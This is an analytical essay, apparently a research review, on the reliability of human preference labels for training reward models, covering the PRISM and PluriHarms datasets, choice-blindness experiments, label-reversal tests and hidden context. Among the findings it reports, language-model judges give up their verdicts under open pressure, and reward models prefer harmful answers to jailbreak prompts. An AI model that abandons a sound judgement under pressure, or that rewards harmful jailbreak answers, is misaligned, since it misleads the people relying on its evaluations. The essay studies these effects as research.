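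I expect the tests to be better at finding unstable answers than at explaining them. On Zaller and Feldman's account, someone with mixed feelings will also change her answer when the same question is repeated. Someone who answers a reworded question differently may reasonably have understood it as a different question.

### The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people in many countries talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) points out that each person was therefore judging answers to their own questions, which ordinary annotators seldom do. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the person scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it. The best-scoring model then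 continued the conversation, giving two replies to each new message for the person to score.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person gave different scores to the same reply, from the same model to the same message, with a gap of at least 15 points. In the most striking case, a user wrote "Hello", the model offered to help, and the user scored that reply 10, 50 and 100. Another user gave both 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

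They classified 25 of the 44 as nonattitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. The often-quoted 57% for nonattitudes is therefore a share of cases they had selected for being inconsistent. They acknowledge that it does not measure how common nonattitudes are among labels in general.

The temporal test didn't produce this breakdown either, because all 44 cases had failed it. The researchers assigned the types largely by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classed all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as nonattitudes, along with 7 of the 8 factual answers and none of the other 18 cases. Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the types are meaningful, but a strong link between content and type was close to guaranteed because they had used content to assign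 the types.

### Were these really separate occasions?

A temporal test needs time to pass, and in many of these cases probably very little did. PRISM showed two replies from the chosen model side by side, so the easiest way for one person to get the same reply twice from one model was in a single turn. Several of the published examples are remarks from the middle of a conversation, such as "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled". Hardly anyone would type that in two separate conversations and get the same reply word for word. More likely, the two identical replies were on the screen together.

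The greeting must be at least partly an exception. No turn in PRISM showed more than two replies from one model, so the three scores came from at least two turns. The greeting may also have appeared beside different replies each time. A plain "How can I help you?" might look worse beside a warmer greeting than beside another plain one. PRISM is public, so researchers could check which replies appeared together.

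Kirk and colleagues found that the scores cluster at exactly 50, which is what the slider records if nobody moves it. Of the nine repeated replies that Ghafouri and colleagues give as examples from PRISM, four, including the greeting, have a score of exactly 50. Someone who has scored one of two identical replies may not bother to score the other. That 50 would be missing data, and the gap between it and the other score would not be evidence of their preferences. The greeting would still have scores of 10 and 100, which can't come from an untouched slider.

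Kirk and colleagues had made a similar check on 44 cases, apparently a different set, in which one person scored identical replies. This usually happened because two related models had given the same answer to an opening message. Half of these pairs of scores were within about a point of each other, and three-quarters were within 6.25 points. When different people scored an identical reply, the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. So scores for the same text varied far more between people than within one person. This is a fairly easy test of consistency, though, because people could often see that the two replies were the same.

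### One in five or more than half?

The 44 cases came from a larger search of PRISM for similar items scored by the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 such pairs, and the scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 of them (19.9%). Only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, the replies differed at least slightly, so the person may have had a reason to score them differently.

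They also report that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of the similar pairs she rated. That figure can't describe the same 683 pairs, because an earlier version of the results counted 103 annotators with at least one conflict, about 27% of those with a pair to check. The typical annotator therefore had none.

The 56.4% seems to come from a much bigger pool in their appendix, which has 43,933 similar pairs and a conflict rate of 54.9%. Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 pairs of opening replies in PRISM, where each pair is two models' answers to the same message. The two totals are close, so the bigger pool probably consists mainly of these pairs. If so, a gap of 15 points usually means that someone preferred one model's answer to another's, which is what the slider was supposed to record.

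I therefore put little weight on the claim that the typical annotator contradicts herself more than half the time. The 19.9% is a better starting point, but it is probably too high an estimate of how often people change their score for an unchanged reply.

### Rewording a harmful request

The harm ratings in the *PluriHarms* dataset (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) allow a test of rewording. The researchers asked 100 people in the United States to imagine that a chatbot had given a helpful and accurate answer to each of the same 150 requests, and to score how harmful that would be. They anchored the scale with a question about today's weather in Seattle at 0 and a request for help trafficking children at 100.

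Nobody saw the same request twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find seven pairs with similar meanings. One researcher then judged that three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words:

| Pair | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Scores over 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
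| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Together these give an overall figure of 16.7%, or 47 of 281 pairs of scores. Only five of the 47 come from the Goldman Sachs questions, because almost everyone considered those harmless and their scores could differ little. A different set of three question pairs could easily have produced 5% or 25%.

The two requests about the reactor aren't clearly equivalent. The first is about ignoring alarms while rapidly increasing the reaction, and the second is about getting the most power out of the reactor while suppressing its automatic shutdown. Both are dangerous, but the second sounds more like a misguided attempt at efficiency. The group as a whole scored it 15 points lower, which suggests that people saw a difference in meaning that the researcher didn't. It is much harder to explain in this way why one person gave the first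 request 100 and the second 0.

The app questions differ too. In the first, the user asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while in the second, the user asks for "detailed steps" and mentions only that they are studying the subject. For another pair, about self-injury, the researcher decided that a stated protective purpose made a request less harmful. By that rule, the first app question should be milder. But the group averages were nearly the same, so the large individual gaps must have gone in both directions. This makes the app pair the better evidence of instability, or at least of people noticing different things.

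The test most needs a control group who see the same wording twice. Some people who judge a borderline request on a 100-point scale will give it 35 the first time and 70 the second, even if the wording is the same. Rewording would add almost nothing to the instability if this happened in 15% of cases, but would explain most of it if it happened in 2%. Jenke and King found that about a quarter of people switched between invented candidates when the question stayed the same, so researchers can't rule out a figure as high as 15%.

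Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, two of whom (about 13%) shifted by at least 15 points on reworded requests.

For the other four pairs, the researcher judged one request more harmful than the other. In 31 of 392 cases, people scored the supposedly worse request more than 15 points lower. One person gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. It is hard to think of a moral outlook that would produce those scores, and the person may have misread the scale.

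These four pairs also inflate the rate of conflicting scores that Ghafouri and colleagues report for PluriHarms, which is 240 of 673 similar pairs, or 35.7%. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 are cases in which someone correctly scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, and their later analysis counts those responses as consistent.

### Strict raters and the top of the scale

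The third main finding is that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. Nobody scored the same item twice, so "inconsistent" here refers to a person's scores on different requests with the same theme. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided that by how much that person's scores varied across random sets of requests, and counted people with a high ratio as inconsistent.

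But requests within a theme can deserve different scores. Li and colleagues deliberately generated requests ranging from benign to clearly harmful. Someone who scores a question about how locks work at 5 and a request for help with a silent burglary at 95 is making a sensible distinction, but it raises her ratio, so she looks less consistent than someone who gives everything about locks a 90.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that people with lower ratios gave harsher scores. The correlation was −0.65, and the more consistent half scored requests about 13 points higher on average. They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. A simpler possibility is that strict raters run out of scale. Suppose two people agree about which requests are worse, but the strict one would add 40 points to every score if the scale didn't stop at 100:

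| Rater | Four mild requests | Four dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 50, 60, 70, 80 |
| Strict | 40, 50, 60, 70 | 90, 100, 100, 100 |

The lenient rater's ratio is about 0.19 in both themes. The strict rater's is 0.28 for the mild requests and 0.04 for the dangerous ones, which averages 0.16. The strict rater therefore looks more consistent, although neither person has contradicted herself. Comparing each person with her own baseline corrects for people who use only a narrow part of the scale, but it doesn't remove this effect.

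A ceiling can produce a correlation in the direction Ghafouri and colleagues found. But my example gives only a modest difference, and lenient raters who bunch their scores near zero would have the opposite effect, so the ceiling may not explain a correlation as strong as −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues could check by leaving out the requests that most people scored near the top and recalculating the correlation.

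The 18.6% looks like an arithmetical mistake. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and called it harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They did this using everyone, then using only the more consistent half (those with low ratios), then using only the less consistent half. Compared with using everyone, the majority changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) with the more consistent half and for 11 with the less consistent half. The only obvious way to get close to 18.6% is to add the 11 to the 17, which gives 18.7%, but the 11 came from removing the more consistent annotators.

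Even 11.3% should be compared with the share of verdicts that would change by chance. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline requests, so many of the majorities were probably narrow. If 52 of 100 people consider a request harmful, a random 50 of the 100 will have the opposite majority more than a quarter of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't report how many verdicts changed when they removed half the annotators at random.

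### Scoring one reply or choosing between two

Kirk and colleagues used a slider partly because researchers can turn scores into rankings but not the reverse. However, a ranking derived from scores may differ from the one people would have given if asked to choose.

In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover tested a change of format. They had people and a language model score replies from 1 to 7 and also choose between the replies in pairs. The preferences implied by the two formats disagreed about 60% of the time, for both people and the model. Random choices would disagree only half the time if every pair had a winner. But two replies can easily get the same score out of seven, so much of the disagreement presumably came from pairs that tied in one format and had a winner in the other, and less than 60% of preferences actually reversed.

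Some of the differences were systematic, however. People gave higher scores to replies packed with information, but paid more attention to accuracy when they compared two replies.

The psychologist Christopher Hsee had found a similar pattern in 1996 with second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the one in good condition, but people who saw both offered more for the one with more entries. A torn cover is easy to judge on its own, whereas few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000. Similarly, an annotator may not notice that a reply has a date wrong until she sees another reply with a different date.

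A more recent test suggests that comparisons don't always give better labels. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tuhina Tripathi and colleagues used language models as judges and added superficially attractive features to the weaker replies. This changed the judges' verdict in about 35% of cases when they compared replies, but in only 9% when they scored them separately. A comparison draws attention to whatever differs between two replies, which may be a factual error or a confident tone. The percentages may not carry over to human judges.

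Neither format is simply correct. Chatbot users normally see one reply at a time, so scoring replies separately is closer to their experience, but they would presumably want to know about an error that only a comparison reveals. PRISM's opening turn combines the two formats, since people scored each reply on its own slider with up to three other replies visible.

### The screen and the single score

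The arrangement of questions on a screen can affect labels. For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Christoph Kern, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues asked annotators whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language, and randomly assigned each annotator to one of five versions of the task. Some saw the two questions together, and others saw them separately and in different orders. The share of tweets marked as hateful or offensive varied considerably between versions, and so did the predictions of models trained on the labels.

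*Bias in the Loop* (2025), a follow-up experiment by Jacob Beck, Eckman, Kern and Frauke Kreuter, tested how people check AI suggestions. When people had to correct any error they flagged, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. This was clearly carelessness, but the design of the task had encouraged it. Both experiments involved classification or checking rather than a choice between replies, so they show that such effects are possible in preference labelling, but not how large they are.

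A single overall label also combines several judgements. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo compared overall quality scores with separate labels for specific types of error. The overall scores reflected most types of error reasonably well but gave too little weight to factual ones. Asking annotators about facts directly didn't fully solve this, because they noticed fewer factual errors when a reply sounded assertive.

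People may still care about the truth. Before they talked to any models, PRISM's participants rated factual accuracy among the most important qualities a model could have, averaging nearly 90 out of 100. But their ratings of the different qualities correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a reply. Kirk and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the qualities people rated as important weren't always relevant to their conversations.

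The PRISM scores also varied somewhat with how a reply looked. Other things being equal, replies with numbered or bulleted lists scored about 7 points higher, and replies with line breaks about 11 points lower. Refusals scored about 9 points lower. These are correlations, and all the features Kirk and colleagues examined together explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

### Missing preferences, different readings and carelessness

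The greetings are the cases where people most likely had no preference to report. Few people have views about how a chatbot should say hello, and a 100-point slider forces them to invent a fine distinction. But PRISM has only 18 inconsistent cases involving greetings, and some of those may be untouched sliders. The factual answers are weaker evidence of missing preferences. A person who scores a correct explanation of the rules of geocaching at 89 and then at 15 may well have a lasting preference for correct explanations and have made a mistake with one of the scores.

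There is better evidence that annotators interpret the task differently. In *Diverging Preferences*, Michael Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined datasets in which several people had compared the same pairs of replies. They found ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into unclear requests, style, refusals and annotation errors. Most disagreements came from causes such as unclear requests or differences in taste, not from mistakes. If a user asks for "a short poem" and one reply has four lines while the other has fourteen, two careful annotators may disagree about which one met the request.

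The word "harmful" is just as open to interpretation. One of the requests that divided people most in PluriHarms was about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. Some people may have scored the request by its scholarly purpose and others by the worst use of the answer. Li and colleagues regard such disagreement as a sign of differing values, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues use the same ratings to argue that many judgements are unstable. Nobody scored the same request twice, so the dataset can't show how much of the disagreement comes from differing values and how much from unstable judgements.

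Li and colleagues do have some evidence that the ratings reflect something lasting about the person giving them. Models predicted a person's scores better when adapted to that person's other scores, which wouldn't help if people answered at random. Some of that improvement may only reflect that some people score everything high. Traits such as age, education, politics and moral outlook were much less useful for predicting scores, explaining about 2% of the variation, or 7% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact. So if values explain the disagreement, they are mostly values that a demographic questionnaire would miss.

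Carelessness is the obvious explanation for a few of the PRISM cases. In two of them, a model merely repeated the user's message. One user scored this non-answer 47 and 1, and another scored it 91 and 50. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness can't explain most of the inconsistency, because the inconsistency also appears among people who pass attention checks and varies with the content. But people who pass an attention check can still get bored an hour later, and they are probably most careless with content that gives them little to judge, such as greetings, where they are also least likely to have a preference.

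## Whether labelling errors average out in reward models, and what corrects them

The usual practical defence of training on preference labels, even when annotators contradict themselves, is that random mistakes should largely cancel. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, and averaging over them should reduce random error much as it does when political scientists average many survey questions. This defence works for some kinds of error.

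### When errors cancel

Suppose an annotator picks the better of two replies 87% of the time. (If everyone wavered equally, that figure would produce the 23% switching rate that Jenke and King found.) If five such annotators label the same pair independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time:

10 × 0.87³ × 0.13² + 5 × 0.87⁴ × 0.13 + 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.98

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five annotators are right.

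Now suppose the weaker reply sounds confident enough to sway every annotator, so that each picks the better reply only 45% of the time. By the same calculation, the majority of five annotators is right about 41% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. With 101 annotators the figure falls to about 16%, so collecting more labels makes the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

Developers rarely pay for five labels per pair, and often they don't need to, because a reward model combines what it learns from similar pairs. If people prefer replies that answer the question, that pattern will show up across thousands of comparisons even when many individual labels are wrong.

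Even random errors increase the number of labels a developer has to pay for. Suppose annotators would choose A over B 60% of the time, but random errors reverse 13% of the labels. A's share falls to 0.6 × 0.87 + 0.4 × 0.13, or 57.4%. Its lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 7.4, so the developer needs about (10/7.4)², or 1.8, times as many labels to measure that lead equally well. If random errors reversed 40% of the labels, the developer would need 25 times as many.

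Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this defence. They say that an annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. But they object that the usual statistical model treats two other cases the same way. In one, the annotator has no preference. In the other, the choice depends on something the reward model shouldn't learn, such as the wording of the question or the position of the replies. The first case mostly wastes labels, because random choices cancel out. The second is like the earlier example of the confident tone, where the errors lean in the same direction and so don't average out.

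### Swapped choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) challenges preference labels more radically, on the basis of choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has replaced their choice with the option they rejected.

The effect comes from an experiment in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted everything said afterwards. They explained the false choices as confidently and in as much detail as the real ones.

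Wu tried something similar with 50 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After four of the choices, the next page showed the reply they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91%, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant picked a reply explaining that the name "morning star" refers to Venus. When shown the other reply, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

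People who missed most of the swaps could still make very repeatable choices, so missing a swap doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, repeated the card trick with 40 people and then showed them all the pairs again. People chose the same face 93.3% of the time when nobody had swapped the faces, 56.6% after a swap, and 43.8% after a swap they hadn't noticed. Some of them may have remembered their answers, since the second round followed soon after the first. The experiment also shows that the swap changed what people chose later, which fits Slovic's view that asking can shape a preference.

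Wu's own data contain signs that people remembered what they had preferred. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, the explanation described the reply the participant had chosen, while 21% described the one that replaced it. Most of the other explanations were too vague to match to either reply.

People may also notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a screen, with eight swaps each. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps at once. When shown all the pairs afterwards, they picked out 84% of the swapped ones and wrongly picked few others. Their pupils also widened at swapped pictures they hadn't mentioned. Nine of the ten participants who never reported a swap during the task said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. These swaps were easier to spot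 than a card trick, so the percentages don't apply to Wu's study. But nine of Wu's participants also described the manipulation in a questionnaire after flagging none of their swaps.

Wu replies that it makes no difference if annotators notice an error but don't mention it, because the platform stores a wrong label either way. That is true if the platform has recorded the wrong choice, so a developer who asks annotators to review and explain their choices shouldn't expect to catch many misclicks. But ordinary platforms don't swap people's answers, so we can't use the 91% to estimate how many labels are wrong.

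Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are now well behind the best models. After a model had picked a reply, the experimenter calmly thanked it for preferring the other one. Nine models accepted the swap at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Four of the fifteen became significantly easier to mislead when they had given only a letter and no reasons, with DeepSeek-R1 going from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open pressure worked far better. The typical model gave in 91% of the time when told that the other reply was much better and that it should reconsider. These results are a reason to be careful with any set-up in which a person or another model questions the judge's verdicts, but they don't affect a judge that labels each pair once with no follow-up.

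### Reversing labels on purpose

In the remaining experiments, Wu tested how much damage wrong labels do, using HH-RLHF, the public dataset of about 161,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. Wu reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels at random and trained reward models on the result. One set started from DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, and the other from Gemma, which has 2 billion.

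Wu tracked two measures on comparisons the models hadn't seen. Pairwise accuracy is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the reply people chose. The reward margin is how much higher that score is on average. The margin halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy moved much less:

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
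|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

Wu calls accuracy "virtually unchanged", which is fair when 10% of the labels are wrong. When 50% are wrong, the labels are random, so the 17.4-point drop in accuracy is everything the model had learned beyond guessing. At 30%, it had already lost about a quarter of that.

The small fall in accuracy at 10% understates how much the model's rankings changed. The corrupted model ranked about 11% of the test pairs differently from the clean one. Since accuracy dropped by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right.

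The Bradley–Terry formula predicts the halved margin, which makes it less alarming. If 90% of people choose A over B, the scores should differ by about 2.2. If a fifth of the labels are reversed at random, A's share drops to 74%, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.05. A model that fits these labels perfectly will therefore still score A higher, but by less than half the original margin. When people are almost evenly split, it takes about 25% wrong labels to halve the margin. Wu's two figures fall on either side of this range of roughly 20–25%. A smaller margin weakens the reward relative to the penalty for straying from the starting model, but a developer can reduce the penalty to compensate.

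A change in the ranking is more serious, and Wu tested its effects by using the reward models to select replies. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the reply it scored highest, and the clean reward model scored the selected replies. Selection by the clean model raised the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. But the corrupted models' own scores kept rising as they had more replies to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady progress.

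The result at 50% was bound to happen, since a model trained on random labels has no basis for choosing between replies. The shrinking gain at lower rates is better evidence that wrong labels lead to worse picks. But no people judged the replies, so "worse" here means further from what the clean reward model would have picked, and that model had also learned from imperfect labels. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels already in the dataset were wrong, based on the roughly 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. That estimate looks low, because if both groups applied the same standard and made independent mistakes equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about a quarter of the time. Some of the disagreement was probably a matter of taste, though.

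In another test, Wu chose which 30% of labels to reverse. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, while reversing those on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. This is surprising, because a model should learn least from pairs whose two responses the clean model scores almost equally. Wu's explanation is that these pairs contribute disproportionately to what the model learns. But annotators with no preference would mislabel only about half of these pairs, and Wu reversed them all. Assigning those labels at random would have been a more realistic test.

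Random reversals also don't imitate context effects well, so the experiments give a fair idea of how carelessness affects a reward model, but not of how a misleading cue does. If annotators favour confident replies, those who supply the test labels will favour them too, so a reward model that has learned to reward confidence will show no drop in accuracy or margin on the test. Wu likewise warns that corrections designed for random noise won't remove errors that follow a pattern.

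### When nobody has made a mistake

A reward model can also go wrong even when every label is an honest and steady preference. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trace this to what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects the label but isn't in the reward model's input. Examples might include who the annotator was, which instructions she had, or what day it was.

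They proved that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

Suppose 60 annotators love rhyme and 40 love jokes. They compare three poems: the rhyming goldfish poem A, the humorous goldfish poem B, and C, a clumsy imitation of B.

| Comparison | 60 rhyme lovers choose | 40 joke lovers choose | Result |
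|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A wins 60% |
| A and C | A | C | A wins 60% |
| B and C | B | B | B wins 100% |

A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. C averages 20%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most annotators prefer A to B. If the developer had left out C, A would have come first. More labels from the same people wouldn't change this.

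The rhyme lovers could make A, their favourite, win by lying. If they all marked C above B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A on top with 60%. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count gives voters a reason to lie in this way, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who want to influence a model have the same incentive.

The proof assumes unlimited labels, every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can give each reply any score. Real reward models are trained on only a few replies to each prompt and have to generalise, so the Borda count is an idealised description of how they score replies.

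Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that the reward model will normally rank replies by their average value to the annotators if the hidden influences are independent from reply to reply and equally large for all of them. This states more exactly what the claim that errors cancel requires. Momentary lapses may come close to meeting the condition, but a taste for rhyme doesn't, because it always favours the same poem.

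Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from the paper, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American scheme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant annoys each of 80 richer students by 1 point and benefits each of 20 poorer students by 10 points. The average benefit is 1.2 points per student, but the labels go 80 to 20 against mentioning it. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

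They then looked at a real case of hidden context. Some HH-RLHF annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, and developers often train a single reward model on both sets of labels. They trained reward models on each set separately and on both together, then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Labels used for training | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Matched people's choice of the more helpful reply |
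|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model had no way of knowing which question each label answered, and it ended up in between.

As a partial remedy, the researchers trained models that predict a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. A wide range suggests that something unseen is pulling the labels in different directions. When they judged replies by the bottom of the range, the better version preferred the harmful answer to 13.4% of the jailbreaks, compared with 32.1% when they did not, and still matched 66.2% of the helpfulness choices. As expected, the predicted ranges also accounted for more of the variation in the combined data than in either single set, but a developer who had only the combined data could not have made that comparison.

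### What the datasets reward

A developer can also look for patterns in the labels before training on them. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for seven public datasets, leaving out questions with a correct answer. They used a small neural network to find the main ways in which paired replies differed, and a language model to describe each difference. They then estimated how much each difference changed a reply's chance of being preferred, controlling for length because people often prefer longer replies.

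The largest effect on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' replies, was that replies that refused a request won 31 percentage points less often. Many of the refused requests were toxic, and the voters usually chose the unsafe answer. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, replies that went along with violent or illegal requests won 14 points less often. Jokes and informality helped replies on Reddit but hurt them in other datasets. Developers often mix such datasets, which creates hidden context on a large scale.

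Some patterns in preference labels can be misleading. In the Community Alignment dataset, replies that stressed environmental sustainability won 34 points less often, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. The annotators were probably right to prefer the other reply, but a reward model could learn to mark down sustainability even where it is relevant. The same could happen with HH-RLHF, where replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 points less often. The annotators may only have wanted an answer, but a model may learn from their choices never to admit doubt.

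A dataset can also show people's preferences only about things that differ between the replies they compare. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instructions, but their replies differed in different ways. PRISM's replies came from 21 models and differed mostly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment's replies came from one model told to express diverse values, and they differed more in content. So whatever the annotators cared about, we can learn more about refusals from PRISM's labels and more about values from Community Alignment's.

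These patterns are correlations, so a feature may just occur alongside what people actually liked. But there is some evidence that the method picks up people's reasons. When annotators had explained a choice in writing, a language model judged that 60% of the explanations matched one of the features found in that pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

Movva and colleagues then reversed up to 1,000 LMArena labels in which voters had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe answer in 8.9% of a standard set of safety tests, where guessing would score 25%. After the change it scored 46.2%, and its other abilities hardly changed. This is a large improvement for so few labels, but it isn't clear that the reversals corrected any errors, because the voters may well have wanted the unsafe answers. The designers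 were entitled to overrule the voters if the labels are supposed to extend the designers' judgement, but if the labels are supposed to show what visitors prefer, the researchers replaced valid answers with their own.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

Collecting more labels corrects for random error, and the arithmetic above is good evidence that this works. Developers can also get more information from each label by choosing the comparisons carefully. In the standard model, as Liu and colleagues explain, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the annotator picks A. This is 0.25 for an even split and 0.0475 for a 95–5 split, so a close call gives about five times as much information as an obvious one if the replies differ equally in other respects. But a stray cue is also most likely to decide the answer when the call is close.

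Liu and colleagues also describe methods that estimate how reliable each annotator is and send more questions to the reliable ones. These methods measure reliability by how closely an annotator's choices follow a single set of scores shared by everyone. An annotator who consistently prefers funny poems would get a low rating if most others prefer rhyming ones, so the methods are better suited to judging facts than poems. Dropping inconsistent annotators is similarly risky because it may remove people who draw finer distinctions.

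Annotators who have no opinion about a pair need a "no preference" button. The surveys about fictitious issues are good evidence that such an option filters out many invented answers, though it will also remove some real but mixed feelings, and annotators in a hurry may use it to skip hard pairs. To test the button, a developer could give it to a random half of the annotators, repeat some of the pairs later, and see whether that half's remaining labels are more consistent. Counting a tie as half a vote for each side, as Christiano and colleagues did, trains the reward model to give the two sides similar scores, while discarding the pair loses that information.

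The remedy for context effects is to vary the context, which turns an error all annotators share into a random one. Suppose annotators favour the reply on the left, so that they are right 97% of the time when the better reply is on the left and 45% when it is on the right. If all five annotators see each pair in the same order, the majority is almost always right for half the pairs and right 41% of the time for the rest, or about 70% overall. If the software shuffles the sides separately for each annotator, each is right 71% of the time on average, and the majority is right about 85% of the time, for the same labelling cost.

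Varying the wording can help in the same way, though the survey evidence is less encouraging. In Schuman and Presser's questions about crime, averaging the answers to two opposite statements still didn't match the result of a direct choice. Shuffling can't correct for a cue inside the reply, such as its length or confident tone. For those, a developer has to look for the pattern, as Movva and colleagues did, or have someone check the facts separately.

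If annotators interpret the task differently, the developer needs clearer criteria. The HH-RLHF experiment supports asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately, since a model trained on labels for one was much better at that task than at the other. The developer still has to decide how to weigh the two, but can do so openly. Clearer criteria may do little to reduce wavering, since Jenke and King found no clear improvement when they tested rewritten survey questions.

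Interviews can show which criteria need work, just as Hansen, Francis and Greening's conversations revealed that some people had altered the stories they were judging. If 15% of annotators share a misreading, a random sample of only 20 has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.85²⁰) of including at least one of them, though the interviewer still has to ask a question that reveals the misreading.

Wu also makes sensible recommendations that the experiments didn't test, such as asking annotators how confident they are or having them state their criteria before they choose.

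### What it costs to check

A developer has to know which problem the labels have before paying for a remedy. Suppose the developer is buying 10,000 comparisons and has annotators repeat 500 of them, chosen at random, long enough afterwards to have forgotten their answers. If 23% of the repeated labels flip, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.23 × 0.77 / 500) ≈ 0.037

or about 4 percentage points. At Lambert's estimate of one to ten dollars a label, the check costs $500 to $5,000, an extra 5%. Getting five labels for every comparison would cost $40,000 to $400,000 more.

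If all labellers waver equally, a flip rate between 19% and 27% means that roughly 11% to 16% of labels are slips. The developer could then work out how many extra labels would make up for them.

The same 500 repeats can also test whether the position of the replies affects people's choices. The developer would keep the replies in place in 250 repeats and swap their sides in the other 250. If people flip noticeably more often after a swap, position is influencing them. But with groups that size, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a small effect could go unnoticed.

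The check can't reliably identify careless individuals, because 500 repeats spread over 40 annotators come to about 12 each, and the margin of error on one person's flip rate would be around 24 points. It also won't detect a consistent misreading of "helpful".

Some of this has to happen before labelling starts. The consistency tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose work only if the dataset has repeated and reworded items, a random order and a record of who answered what. Shuffling the order and keeping anonymous annotator numbers takes almost no effort during labelling, but a developer who has thrown that information away can't recover it from the labels.
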